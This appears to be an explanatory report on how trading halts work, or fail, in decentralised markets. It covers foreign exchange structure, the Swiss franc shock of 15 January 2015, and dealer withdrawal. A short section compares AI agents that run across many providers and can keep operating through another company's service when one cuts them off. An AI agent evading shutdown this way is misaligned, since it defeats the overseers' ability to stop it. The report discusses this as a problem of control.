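# Halting global markets that have no central authority: foreign exchange and AI agents across borders

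## How currency trading works without a central exchange

The foreign exchange market, where companies, investors, banks and governments exchange currencies, is the largest financial market in the world. Their trades determine exchange rates, and with them the cost of imports and of debts in foreign money. Every three years the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks, coordinates a survey of the market. For April 2025, authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected figures from more than 1,100 banks and other dealers. The BIS's preliminary release, *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), put turnover at $9.6 trillion a day. *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (Huang, Krohn and Sushko, 2025) gives the final figure as $9.5 trillion, 27% more than in April 2022. US tariff announcements had unsettled investors that month.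 Huang and colleagues estimate that the news accounted for about $1.5 trillion of the daily total, so turnover in a quiet April would probably have been closer to $8 trillion.

Trade in goods accounts for little of this turnover. Non-financial customers made up only 5% of turnover in the BIS survey, and the rest was among banks, funds and other financial firms. The US dollar was on one side of 89% of trades. Just under a third of turnover was spot trading, the exchange of one currency for another at the current price. The largest share, 42%, was FX swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later, often within a week.

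Currency trading is an over-the-counter (OTC) market, which means that parties trade directly with each other or through many competing platforms rather than on a central exchange. Trading runs continuously from early Monday morning in Asia and the Pacific until Friday afternoon in the Americas. It is thinnest in the late New York afternoon, when the Asian trading day is just beginning.

### One trade from start to finish

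Suppose a German manufacturer owes an American supplier $20 million and has to sell euros to pay. Its treasurer goes to a dealer, a bank that quotes prices to clients and trades on its own account. The treasurer can telephone, use the bank's own trading website, or use a multi-dealer platform, which sends a request to several banks at once. Electronic trading accounted for 59% of global turnover in April 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, and voice trading for more than a third. Each dealer answers with two prices, one at which it will buy euros and a slightly higher one at which it will sell them. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price is the spread, a measure of what trading costs.

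On most platforms of this kind, the trade is not yet final when the treasurer clicks on the best quote. *The foreign exchange market* (Chaboud, Rime and Sushko, 2023) describes a practice called last look, in which the dealer's computer takes some milliseconds to check the client's credit and whether its own price is still current, and may then refuse the trade. Quotes on the screen can therefore overstate liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. A dealer may also show the same quote on many platforms at once, knowing that it can refuse some of the requests.

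If the dealer accepts, it now holds euros that it may not want, and it loses money if the euro falls. In the 1990s it would have sold them straight away to another dealer, who might have sold them on again. Traders called this the hot potato. Large dealers now prefer to wait for another client who wants to buy euros, a practice called internalisation. Chaboud and colleagues cite an estimate that the wait may be as short as one minute for a pair as busy as the euro and the dollar. Huang and colleagues report that dealers in the main trading centres matched more than 80% of their clients' spot trades in this way in April 2025. Closing the platforms where dealers trade with each other would not stop this matching, because it happens within each dealer, and the rest of the market sees little of it. A client's order may reach the dealer through a multi-dealer platform, whose operator could close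 that route, but the client could then telephone the dealer or use its website.

If no such client turns up, the dealer can sell its euros on one of two inter-dealer platforms: EBS, the main one for the euro, the yen and the Swiss franc against their usual partners, or LSEG Matching (formerly Reuters), the main one for sterling and the Australian and Canadian dollars. Both work much like an exchange, ranking anonymous orders by price and then by time of arrival, and both forbid last look. Two traders can deal there only if a line of credit connects them, directly or through their banks. Volume on these platforms has fallen a good deal since the 2008 financial crisis. However, Chaboud and colleagues note that most participants still treat the platforms' prices as public reference prices, from which dealers work out their own quotes, and that trading tends to return to the platforms when markets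 become turbulent.

The money moves two business days after the trade. For most of the market's history this was the most dangerous step, since one side could pay and the other fail before paying in return. On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank, after its trading partners had paid it Deutsche marks but before it had paid them dollars in New York. Other banks then withheld payments until they had received what they were owed, and the international payment system stalled for a time. The authorities were entitled to close a bank on their own territory, but the damage spread abroad because they did so between the two payments.

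Central banks' response to that danger led to CLS, a specialised settlement institution that opened in 2002. Both parties to a trade send CLS their payment instructions. CLS checks and matches the instructions, stores them until the agreed date, and then settles both payments at the same time, so neither party pays without being paid. It now settles over $8 trillion of payments a day in 18 currencies, though this figure should not be compared directly with turnover because each trade produces two payments. Members pay in only their net balances, which cuts the cash they need by over 96%.

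Shutting down CLS would be a poor way to halt currency trading. The parties have already agreed their trades by the time CLS receives them, so a shutdown would leave them with unpaid debts and would not directly prevent new trades. CLS also handles only 18 currencies, which do not include the Chinese renminbi, a currency on one side of 8.5% of trades in the BIS survey. A failure at CLS would certainly discourage trading, but it would do so by making trading more dangerous. The IMF found in October 2025 that outages in critical payment systems significantly impair liquidity in currency markets.

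### Trading firms, prime brokers and futures

Banks used to be the only firms that quoted prices to everyone else. Since the 2000s they have competed with principal trading firms, which are non-banks that trade their own money by computer and often quote prices too. Together with hedge funds, these firms made up 8% of global turnover in 2025, which understates their role in setting prices. On EBS in 2022, computer programs run by non-banks, mostly principal trading firms, accounted for a little over 40% of volume, while people entering orders by hand accounted for about 15%. Chaboud and colleagues describe the firms as lightly capitalised and more reliant than banks on speed and on price links with other markets.

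A non-bank firm that is too small to get credit from hundreds of banks individually uses a prime broker, a large bank that lets the client trade with many others in the bank's name and on its credit. This arrangement opened the inter-dealer platforms to non-banks, but a prime broker can end a client's access by withdrawing its credit.

Some currency trading does take place on exchanges. Currency futures, which are standard contracts to exchange currencies at a later date, trade mainly on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 23 hours a day on weekdays. In April 2022, exchange-traded futures and options added less than $0.2 trillion a day to an over-the-counter market of $7.5 trillion. Futures have more influence than their share of trading implies, because their daily volume now often exceeds spot volume on the two inter-dealer platforms, and many firms that quote spot prices take their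 reference price from CME. CME can halt trading in its own futures, but it has no authority over a bank in Singapore that quotes the same currencies to a client. During a halt, that bank may find it harder to know what price to quote.

### What a halt requires

A halt here is a deliberate stop to trading or acting, ordered by someone with power over the place or participant concerned. It differs from an outage, which is an unplanned stop after a technical failure, and from a withdrawal, which is a participant's own decision to stop offering prices and binds nobody else. A partial halt covers some venues or participants while the others carry on. A venue is any trading platform, whether an exchange or OTC. A body's stopping power is how much of the activity it can stop, and how quickly.

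For a halt to work, someone has to notice the trouble, have authority over the traders, and get them to obey before the harm is done. Currency markets make all three difficult. Dealers can all see a sharp move in the euro immediately, but they may not see its cause because each knows only its own clients' trades. The IMF also warns that the opacity of over-the-counter derivatives makes monitoring harder for regulators and central banks. There may be only minutes to act. In October 2016, sterling lost almost 9% against the dollar and recovered much of that within minutes. In January 2015, the Swiss franc rose by up to 40% against the euro before the Swiss central bank stepped back in after about 20 minutes.

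The hardest part of halting currency trading is gaining power over the participants. Chaboud and colleagues report more than 30 multi-dealer platforms and similar networks, more than 20 single-dealer platforms, and over a dozen principal trading firms that stream prices directly. Each operator can stop only its own platform or price stream.

Sales desks in the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong handled 75% of turnover in 2025, and those in the United Kingdom alone handled 38%. The BIS counts a trade where the salesperson sits, regardless of where the trade is executed, and 63% of turnover crosses a border, so these figures are not evidence that four governments could stop three quarters of the market. A bank with desks in London and Frankfurt could presumably serve many of the same clients from either. Nearly half of turnover passes through a small group of dominant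 dealers, according to the IMF, and these are mostly large, regulated banks. Concentration among dealers gives their supervisors more leverage over the market than concentration by location does, provided that several supervisors act at once.

Dealers sometimes change their conduct together without a law requiring it. The FX Global Code, a set of 55 voluntary principles that central banks and market participants wrote together, received new guidance in 2021 against holding a client's request for extra time during last look. Many large dealers soon announced that they would end the practice. This is evidence that voluntary rules can work across borders, but the dealers made their announcements separately and at different times, and a halt has to take effect within minutes.

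A market of this kind may not need a central way to halt trading. When volatility rose sharply in April 2025, nobody halted trading, yet spreads held up well and clients could still trade. The BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) calls the market "decentralised and fragmented". In a companion analysis, Huang and colleagues credit that structure with helping the market function smoothly, because participants could move between platforms and dealers absorbed client orders on their own books. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on an episode in which the dealers stayed, so it is limited evidence of how the market would function if they left.

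### A US share and a currency pair

Trading in a US share is also spread across more than a dozen exchanges and many private venues, but one decision can stop all of it. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, an agreement among the exchanges, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share at $25, the band is normally 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Unless traders fill or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause.

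Under the UTP Plan (2021), which covers shares listed on Nasdaq, every participating exchange must halt a share when the share's listing exchange declares a Regulatory Halt. A sister plan does the same for shares listed elsewhere. FINRA's *6120. Trading Halts*, a rule of the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, extends the halt to trading away from exchanges, and FINRA's *5260. Prohibition on Transactions, Publication of Quotations, or Publication of Indications* forbids member firms to trade or quote the share, directly or indirectly, with narrow exceptions. When the exchanges proposed the 2021 rules, they said that they wanted a single entity to hold the authority and that the listing exchange was best placed to judge when to stop and restart trading. The UTP Plan also provides for an Operational Halt, in which one exchange stops trading on its own market while the others may continue.

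Even this system has had gaps, since its price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. As exchanges prepared to open overnight, the participants proposed a simpler set of bands for those hours. The SEC published the proposal for comment in June 2026 in *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The European Union has a looser arrangement under ESMA's *Article 48*, a provision of its main law on securities markets. A major exchange that halts a share must be able to notify the national authorities, who coordinate and decide whether other venues should stop too. The result may be a joint halt, which several independent bodies carry out by agreement after a discussion that the American rule makes unnecessary.

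A currency pair has no listing exchange. The central banks that issue the euro and the dollar don't run the places where people trade them, and no rule requires a dealer in Hong Kong to stop quoting because a platform in London has stopped. Governments can restrict trading on their own territory, and how far they do so varies widely. Chaboud and colleagues describe the constraints on trading the major floating currencies as generally light compared with those on shares and bonds, probably in large part because a currency trade involves no security and always involves the money of two countries. Any halt in such a pair is therefore partial unless many separate bodies choose to act together.

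### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying things or sending messages, with little human direction. It runs on the computers of a host, the person or company responsible for those machines, and often depends on a model, accounts and websites that other companies control. These companies may be in different countries, and each can cut off only what it supplies, much as a currency platform can close only itself. If only one company cuts off the agent, it may continue by using another company's service.

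The comparison between currency trading and AI agents is weaker for detecting trouble. Currency traders all watch the same price, so they notice a sudden jump within seconds. Agents that send messages or place orders through ordinary accounts produce no such common signal, so someone would first have to recognise that scattered actions in several countries are part of one problem. Incentives also differ. A dealer who keeps quoting in a falling market risks the bank's own money and so has a reason to withdraw, whereas the host of a misbehaving agent may bear little of the loss.

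## The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015, minute by minute

Dealers had good reason to withdraw on the morning of 15 January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank (SNB), Switzerland's central bank, stopped supporting the euro against the Swiss franc. Within 20 minutes the franc had risen by 41%. Several firms independently stopped trading for their clients or on their own account, while orders kept arriving from customers who had given instructions in advance. All times here are London time.

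### The 1.20 floor

Investors tend to buy francs in a crisis, and by September 2011 they had pushed the currency so high that the Swiss National Bank (SNB) saw an acute threat to the Swiss economy. It set a floor of 1.20 francs per euro (a lower number means a stronger franc) and said in its press release that it was "prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities". The SNB could always pay because it could create francs. While it stood ready to buy euros at 1.20, nobody had a reason to sell one for less.

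These purchases had raised the SNB's foreign currency holdings to a record 495 billion francs by late 2014 (Treasury & Risk, 2015). The euro was weakening, and many investors expected the European Central Bank to announce large bond purchases on 22 January, which would probably weaken it further. Moser (2015), an alternate member of the SNB's board, recalled that euro-franc trading had grown particularly strongly from mid-November and that the SNB had to intervene in December. The pressure returned in the first half of January. The SNB later said, as quoted in investingLive's *SNB comment on pulling the minimum exchange rate in EURCHF*, that only continual purchases could have maintained the floor, and that they might have expanded its balance sheet to several times Swiss GDP.

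The SNB gave no public sign of this. Its president, Thomas Jordan, called the floor "absolutely central" on 5 January, and its vice president described it as a "pillar" of policy in comments broadcast on 13 January. Bloomberg surveyed 22 economists between 9 and 14 January, and none of them expected the floor to end in 2015. The SNB could hardly have warned the market, because holders of euros would have rushed to sell them to it at 1.20.

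At 09:30 on 15 January, the SNB announced that it was ending the floor with immediate effect and stopping the purchases that supported it. Jordan (2015), in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, explained that the euro had fallen so far against the dollar that it was dragging the franc down with it, so the floor was no longer justified. The SNB withdrew the offer that had held the market up, but it did not halt trading.

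### The evidence

Two sources cover the morning in detail. One is a log, published in Euromoney's *Circuit breakers*, that was kept by FXCM, a broker that lets private individuals trade currencies with borrowed money. The other is a Bank of England study, *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* (Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues, 2017).

The study uses trade reports that regulators had only recently begun to receive. Since February 2014, European Union rules had required firms to report their derivatives trades to databases called trade repositories. The main currency derivatives are forwards, which fix a price now for a later exchange, and options, which give one party the right to make an exchange at a set price. The reports name both parties to each trade, so the researchers could see which dealers were serving clients and which were only trading with each other. They started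 with about 100 million reports from the largest repository, covering November 2014 to March 2015. After removing duplicates and other currencies, they had about 380,000 franc trades.

The Bank of England could see a trade only if at least one party was British. Cielinska and colleagues estimate that their data covered more than half of the Swiss franc derivatives market, measured by the value of outstanding contracts in BIS statistics. From their figures, coverage works out at nearly 90% for options but only about 43% for forwards and swaps, and most of the minute-by-minute findings rest on forwards. The reporting rules did not cover spot trades, so the researchers took spot prices from the inter-dealer platform EBS.

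### From 1.20 to 0.85 and back

For 47 seconds after the announcement, no trade on EBS took place below 1.20. The price then fell quickly. At 09:30:56, according to FXCM's log, the banks that supplied the broker with prices began withdrawing them, and the remaining quotes fell as low as 1.1659. One second later, FXCM's automatic circuit breakers stopped new quotes and trades for its clients. The franc was up 11% against the euro two minutes after the announcement and 19% after seven minutes.

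Some prices in those minutes made no sense. At 09:35:16 FXCM recorded three bids for euros within two seconds, at 1.1078, 0.5696 and 0.9769 francs. In the forwards market, Cielinska and colleagues found three small trades below 0.80, including one at 0.65 for less than $1,000. They also discarded an EBS trade at 0.0015.

The euro reached its low of 0.85 francs at 09:49. It then recovered nearly as fast as it had fallen, and by about 10:10 it was at 1.05, where it stayed for most of the day. Accounts describe the fall to 0.85 as either about 30% or about 41%. Both are right, because the euro lost 29% of its value in francs, which is the same as a 41% rise in the franc's value in euros.

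The number of trades jumped, but their average size shrank so much that the total value traded stayed low for the first 20 minutes. Between 09:30 and 09:35, the researchers counted 268 euro-franc forward trades, nearly 60 times the usual number for a five-minute period. Trading in franc options almost stopped.

The reports show that eleven of the largest dealers were present in the forwards market between 09:30 and 09:50, but only three appeared to be serving clients. The others traded mainly among themselves. Many clients wanted francs, but a dealer who sold to them would have lost money if the franc kept rising. As a group the dealers avoided that position, and for a few minutes they were slight net buyers, which added to the demand. Between 09:50 and 10:10 the number serving clients rose to five, and dealers began to take on larger positions. Most hedge funds, investment funds and companies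 returned only after the price had settled.

Cielinska and colleagues argue that the shortage of willing dealers helps explain why the franc overshot, though they claim only "some evidence" of a link between the overshoot and the lack of liquidity. If 1.05 was roughly the right price without a floor, anyone who bought euros at 0.85 stood to make a large profit within half an hour, and in a liquid market such buyers would have stopped the fall much earlier. The timing is consistent with this, since the price turned as dealers returned to their clients. But the SNB also came back into the market after about 20 minutes, and the effects of its purchases and the dealers' return cannot be separated using the trade reports. Dealers may also have returned because the price had started to recover.

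### Who stopped, and whom each stop bound

FXCM's circuit breakers stayed on until 10:23, halting trading only for its own clients. The halt lasted 52 minutes according to FXCM's log, though the US derivatives regulator later put it at nearly 45. When trading resumed, liquidity was as low as 5% of normal and only three or four banks were quoting consistently.

CME also had automatic protections on its franc futures, some only a month old. One paused trading for a moment so that more orders could arrive. Another stopped trading when the price reached a limit and then reopened it with a wider limit. Both were triggered that day. According to CME Group's *Notice of Emergency Action* (2015), franc futures locked at their limit three times, meaning that buyers were bidding the highest permitted price and nobody would sell to them. Staff then removed the limits because they were preventing futures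 from following the spot price. A dealer using the futures market for a reference price would have had an out-of-date price. *CME price limits caught out by Swiss franc surge*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, suggests that the rule may have added to the disruption. Five days later, CME gave its staff standing authority to remove price limits at any time and to decide whether a scheduled trading halt should go ahead.

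EBS had no circuit breaker and stayed open. Its head, Darryl Hooker, said in Hedgeweek's *Absorbing currency market liquidity shocks* that the platform showed both buying and selling prices for 56% of the first 15 minutes and 96% of the next 15. The rest of the time there was a price on one side only, so by his figures a trader could have found only buyers or only sellers for more than six of the first 15 minutes. This appears to conflict with FXCM's log, which has "no valid quotes on EBS" at 09:35:16, though FXCM may have been describing a moment when one side was missing.

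| Who | What stopped, and when | Whom the stop bound | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNB | Its standing offer to buy euros at 1.20, from 09:30; it returned to the market after about 20 minutes | Only the SNB | All other trading |
| FXCM | Quotes and trades for clients, from 09:30:57 to 10:23 | FXCM's clients | FXCM's debts to the banks; trading elsewhere |
| CME | Franc futures, at the price limit three times before staff removed the limits; CME's notice gives no clock times | Anyone trading these futures on CME | Spot and forward trading |
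| Individual dealers | Most client business in forwards, mainly from 09:30 to 09:50 | Only the dealer concerned | Trading among dealers |
| EBS | Nothing; it had no circuit breaker | Nobody | Trading, at times with prices on one side only |

Each of these stops applied to a single firm or venue, and no two had the same start and end times. The market was thinnest around the time most firms had stopped, but it never closed.

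### The orders that kept arriving

A dealer can stop quoting in a second, but many of the orders that morning had been set in advance. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell at the best price available once the price falls to a chosen level. Someone who had bought euros at 1.20 with a stop-loss order at 1.19 became a seller within about a minute of the announcement, whether or not they had heard the news. Managers at EBS told Finance Magnates that banks and brokers still had to fill their clients' orders, including stop-loss orders and orders to take profits at a set price, and needed a public price at which to do it.

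Banks that had sold options also had to trade. An option seller normally limits its risk by buying or selling the currency as the price moves towards the level set in the contract, and a larger move requires more trading. In *Swiss franc losses blamed on liquidity gap*, traders and risk managers at four dealers said the banks probably lost money because they needed to hedge options on the dollar against the franc and could not do so for most of those 20 minutes.

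People who wanted to protect themselves or profit from the move added new orders to these. ForexLive (2015) reported that foreign exchange committees from eight financial centres said trading programs may have made the first drop steeper.

The dealers' withdrawal therefore did little to reduce the pressure on the price, because it removed firms that might have bought euros and left most of the sellers in place. A halt covering every venue would have stopped both buying and selling until people had time to work out what a euro was worth without the floor. The partial halts could not do this, because when FXCM held back a stop-loss order, similar orders at other brokers still went ahead.

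### How clients came to owe more than they had deposited

Retail brokers let clients hold positions many times larger than their deposits. Suppose a client deposits 2,400 francs and buys 100,000 euros at 1.20 francs each. The floor makes this look fairly safe, and a stop-loss order at 1.19 should limit the loss to 1,000 francs. But if the first price at which the broker can sell is 1.05, the loss is 15,000 francs. The deposit covers 2,400 of that, and the client owes the broker the remaining 12,600.

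The broker then has to cover the debt, as FXCM explained in a 2015 filing reproduced in CapEdge's *Leucadia Transaction*. Whenever a client made a trade, FXCM made an identical one with a bank or other market maker. FXCM passed any profit on to the client, but it had to pay the market maker for any loss whether or not the client paid FXCM. By the end of 15 January, its clients owed it about $275 million.

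FXCM had to hold only about $25 million of capital in the United States. It reported a shortfall of at least $200 million, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016) filed by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The next day the investment company Leucadia lent FXCM $300 million at 10% interest, with the rate rising every quarter. FXCM eventually forgave the debts of about 97% of the clients who owed it money. By the end of September it had recovered $9.4 million.

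The CFTC's complaint also alleges that FXCM's circuit breakers, which the broker called "seatbelts", prevented clients from leaving their positions during the halt, and that FXCM had designed them to catch faulty prices rather than to cope with a real market move. It is hard to say how much this cost clients. A client who sold at 1.1659, just before the halt, would have lost about 3%, compared with more than 12% at 1.05, but few could have done so because the banks were already removing their quotes. Clients who could not trade between 09:31 and 10:23 also avoided a forced sale near 0.85. The halt could not stop losses on positions that clients already held, because those losses changed with the price in markets that stayed open. FX Markets' *Court fines FXCM over SNB undercapitalisation* reported that FXCM agreed in February 2017 to pay $650,000 to settle the charges, which concerned its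 lack of capital.

FXCM's shares fell 92% before the New York market opened on Friday 16 January. Fortune (2015) reported that the SEC then halted trading in the shares and that they did not open that day.

Alpari UK, another retail broker, found no rescuer. It became insolvent within hours, according to LeapRate's *Alpari UK talks fail, company enters administration*, and the administrators blamed its clients' debts. LeapRate's *KPMG confirms* put these debts at £24 million, citing a document for potential buyers of the firm. The administrators told clients who owed money to pay it. Many customers had lost nothing on the franc but had money in their accounts when the firm failed. The UK regulator, the FCA, said in *News for customers of Alpari (UK) Limited* that the firm had more than 100,000 customers, and passed on an early view that their money was intact. They eventually received 82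 cents on the dollar, according to Finance Magnates' *Alpari UK Final Client Money Distribution Totals $0.82 on the Dollar*.

The large banks lost money too, though far less relative to their size. MarketPulse (2015) cited unnamed sources who put the losses at more than $150 million at Citigroup, $150 million at Deutsche Bank and less than $100 million at Barclays. Citigroup's finance chief confirmed only a "modest loss". JPMorgan made money on the day, according to Gandel (2015). The dealers' withdrawal probably limited the losses, because they avoided selling francs while the price was rising. But stopping new business with clients did not protect the positions they already held.

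### Settling the prices afterwards

After the price recovered, firms still had to agree on how low it had fallen. Many orders and contracts depended on whether the market had reached a certain level, and some recorded prices, such as FXCM's 0.5696, were obviously useless. Under EBS's rule, a price counted as the day's official low only if at least 5 million euros had traded at that price within two minutes and two different counterparties had taken part. On that basis, EBS confirmed a low of 0.8500 in a formal message to its customers, which it had never had to do before.

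The official low limited how bad a price a broker could reasonably charge, but it did not settle what price each client should have received at each moment. Many trades had gone through in the first minute at prices that brokers later decided had not really been available. In one case that came before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a client of Saxo Bank, a Danish broker, received confirmation at 09:30:52 that his positions had closed at 1.1860, which left £41,789 in his account. At 11:52 Saxo emailed him that it would amend all trades executed that morning, and the new price put his account deep into debt.

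Saxo argued that it had filled the orders in an "extremely illiquid market" and would correct them to "more accurate levels", according to investingLive's *EUR/CHF* (2015). Bloomberg's *Saxo Ordered to Hand Franc-Trade Details to FSA Amid Complaints* reported that the bank had repriced trades from the half hour after the announcement and stood to lose as much as $107 million. Banks also sought to change trades with each other. Barclays told counterparties that it was cancelling electronic trades from that morning, then tried to negotiate new prices with them, according to industry sources in *Barclays attempted to cancel Swiss franc trades*. A retail broker whose bank demanded a worse price had to pass it on to a client or pay the difference. Some brokers absorbed the losses themselves. Dukascopy, a Swiss broker, announced that it had cancelled no trades and would cover its clients' debts.

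Repricing took the place of a halt that nobody could order. A halt at 09:31 would have prevented trades at prices few people trusted, whereas repricing let those trades happen and then changed their terms. Repricing was as fragmented as the halts had been. Each firm chose its own corrected price, and each client who objected had to go to a regulator, an ombudsman or a court.

They got different answers. The Danish regulator accepted Saxo's method in general but issued two reprimands over how the bank had applied it. A Danish high court ordered Saxo to pay one client more than $300,000 (Abdel-Qader, 2018, *Danish High Court Fines Saxo Bank $320,000 in SNB Dispute*). The British ombudsman awarded more than £150,000 against Saxo's UK arm (Finance Magnates, *UK Financial Ombudsman Rules Against Saxo in SNB Dispute*). In October 2019, almost five years after the trades, Denmark's Supreme Court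 found that the bank had done nothing wrong in executing them at prices below clients' stop-loss levels (Kimberley, 2019, *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case*).

### The following ten weeks

Cielinska and colleagues followed the market until 31 March. They had no record of quotes, so they estimated trading costs from price changes between consecutive trades, leaving out the extreme prices before 10:10 on 15 January. Estimated costs rose sharply that day and stayed higher for the rest of the period. The average forward trade between the euro and the franc was 34% smaller than before. The average option trade was 19% smaller, but this difference was not statistically significant.

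The market also became less connected. The researchers mapped the pairs of firms that traded five-day forwards in both directions on the same day, and counted how many separate groups these pairs formed. The average rose from about 3.5 groups before the announcement to about 4.5 afterwards, although on 15 January there was only one group because dealers were trading heavily with each other. Links between dealers, which join the groups together, fell from about 7% of all links to a little over 5%. This would make it harder for a dealer holding unwanted francs to reach a buyer among another dealer's clients.

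Some of this deterioration would probably have happened even if the floor had ended in an orderly way. While the SNB guaranteed the price, dealers could hold euros against francs with little risk and trade them cheaply. The study cannot separate the effect of losing that guarantee from the damage that the 40 minutes of disorder did to dealers' confidence. The rise in collateral use is easier to link to the shock. The share of short-term forwards in which both sides posted full collateral jumped on 15 January, mostly in trades between dealers, and the change lasted only a few weeks.

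Hedge funds pulled back the most, cutting their total positions in franc derivatives from more than $100 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by the end of March. Pension funds and other long-term investors kept trading much as before. The disturbance hardly spread to the euro against the dollar, the world's busiest currency pair. Trading in that pair was thinner for about an hour after the announcement, and measures of cost and volatility changed little over the following weeks.

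## When dealers and trading programs stop quoting

A dealer can stop quoting without anyone's permission, so withdrawal is the most common way to slow or stop trading in an over-the-counter market. Dealers and trading firms withdrew from the Swiss franc in January 2015, from sterling in October 2016 and from the yen in January 2019. Each firm was protecting its own money, but its withdrawal could make the price fall faster for everyone else.

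### What makes a dealer withdraw

The simplest trigger is a loss limit. Suppose a bank's trading desk buys 10 million euros from a client at $1.1000 and the euro drops to $1.0950. The desk has lost $50,000, and if that is its limit, it has to stop buying. It may also have to sell its euros, adding to the selling it had been absorbing. Limits vary with who is on duty. According to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, some dealers may have withdrawn when sterling crashed in October 2016 partly because their staff at that hour had lower risk limits. A low enough price can persuade a dealer to take more risk, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, but dealers left quickly that night and amplified the fall.

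A volatility limit can act before the firm has lost anything. A trading program tracks how far the price has moved over the last few seconds or minutes, and it widens its spread or stops quoting if the move exceeds a set level. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) describes programs that supply prices in normal conditions and switch off automatically in unusual ones. Because these programs track much the same prices, many can switch off at nearly the same moment without their owners agreeing to it.

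A dealer may also lose its reference price if its program calculates spot quotes from futures prices and the futures exchange pauses. If the dealer kept quoting, a faster trader could buy from it at an old price and sell elsewhere at a new one. Bank Underground gives the loss of reference prices as a possible reason why sterling became harder to trade in 2016, but says it is difficult to know how much weight to put on this explanation.

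Last look, the dealer's right to reject a trade at the last moment, lets dealers stop trading without the rest of the market seeing it. Suppose a client clicks to sell 5 million euros at $1.1000, and the euro falls to $1.0990 in the milliseconds while the dealer's computer checks the request. Accepting would cost the dealer $5,000, so it refuses. The client still has to sell the euros, now at a lower price, and the dealer has learned that someone is selling. Dealers' quotes may stay on the screen while they reject trades, so a client who sees ten dealers quoting may find that only four will trade.

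How long a dealer may hold a request is therefore contentious. Asset managers have complained of holding periods "far in excess" of what risk checks need, according to FX Markets' *Heard anything about the sterling move?*. The head of EBS told Hedgeweek that more customers wanted venues without last look after the franc shock, though he had a commercial interest in saying so because EBS runs one. EBS's rules in 2015 required a standing order in the main currency pairs to stay on the screen for at least a quarter of a second. This prevented traders from showing a price and withdrawing it immediately, but it didn't oblige anyone to post another.

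### Why the sellers stay

A halt stops everyone from trading, but when the firms that offer prices withdraw, forced sellers remain in the market, as happened in the franc shock. Stop-loss orders and option hedging also added to the selling of sterling in October 2016, according to the BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017).

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Ten dealers each buy 10 million of a currency for every 0.1% that its price falls. Each has a limit at which it quits and sells what it has bought to the remaining dealers. The most cautious quits once the fall reaches 0.10%, the next at 0.15%, and so on up to 0.55%.

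If clients sell 100 million, the ten dealers can absorb it if the price falls 0.10%. That fall makes the most cautious dealer quit. The other nine must now hold the whole 100 million, which takes a fall of 0.11%. None of them has a limit below 0.15%, so the price settles 0.11% down.

If clients sell 200 million, it doesn't settle at all:

| Dealers still buying | Fall needed for them to absorb 200 million | Dealers who then quit |
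|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20% | 3 |
| 7 | 0.29% | 1 |
| 6 | 0.33% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 3 |
| 0 | No price | – |

Sales of 179 million would leave six of the ten dealers in the market and the price down by just under 0.30%, but sales of 180 million would drive out all ten. Stop-loss orders can push sales to that level. If clients had stop-loss orders to sell 80 million once the price fell by 0.10%, the first 100 million of sales would trigger them, and every dealer would leave. Halting the whole market at 0.10% would hold those orders back while people looked for more buyers, although the clients might still want to sell when trading resumed.

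The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that dealers who quit also sell what they hold. If they only stopped buying, sales of 200 million would move the price by about 0.22% and only three dealers would quit. It would take sales of 325 million to make all ten quit. The example also leaves out bargain hunters, who may start buying in a real market once the price falls far enough. But they take time to arrive, and a program can reach its limit in much less than a second.

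### Who left the franc market, and who stayed

The most detailed evidence on which traders withdraw comes from the inter-dealer platform EBS. *Judgement Day*, a Bank of England working paper by Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018), uses EBS records for 5 to 23 January 2015 to compare 15 January, the day the SNB dropped its floor, with the days before and after. The records include trades timed to the millisecond and the ten best buying and selling prices every tenth of a second.

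EBS records how each order reaches it, so its data show which trades came from computers. A person at a terminal uses a manual interface, and a program uses an algorithmic one. EBS divides the programs into those run by banks and those run by principal trading firms, hedge funds and similar clients, who trade through a prime broker. Each trade in the data had a label for whoever posted the price and another for whoever accepted it, but the labels did not name the firms.

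Traders supply liquidity when they post a price and use it up when they accept one. For each group, Breedon and colleagues took the share of volume in which it had posted a price and subtracted the share in which it had accepted one. They also measured the effective spread, which is based on how far a trade's price is from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices at that moment. A basis point is 0.01%.

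| Euro–franc trading on EBS, 5–14 January → 15 January | People | Banks' programs | Trading firms' and hedge funds' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volume in which they posted the price | 38.8% → 68.4% | 54.1% → 25.1% | 7.1% → 6.5% |
| Posted minus accepted, percentage points | 19.4 → 33.5 | 12.1 → −1.6 | −31.5 → −31.9 |
| Median effective spread when they posted the price, basis points | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 1.22 | 0.21 → 1.91 |
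| Share of all price variance, by who accepted the price | 17.4% → 1.0% | 45.0% → 90.7% | 37.6% → 8.3% |
| Share of variance in the "efficient" price | 4.4% → 69.2% | 0.3% → 18.1% | 31.5% → 0.9% |

Most of the withdrawal came from the banks' programs. Trading firms and hedge funds traded heavily on prices posted by others, both before and after the shock, so they had little liquidity to withdraw in this currency pair. When their programs did post prices on 15 January, those prices were the worst on offer. Human traders filled much of the gap, at narrower spreads than either group's programs.

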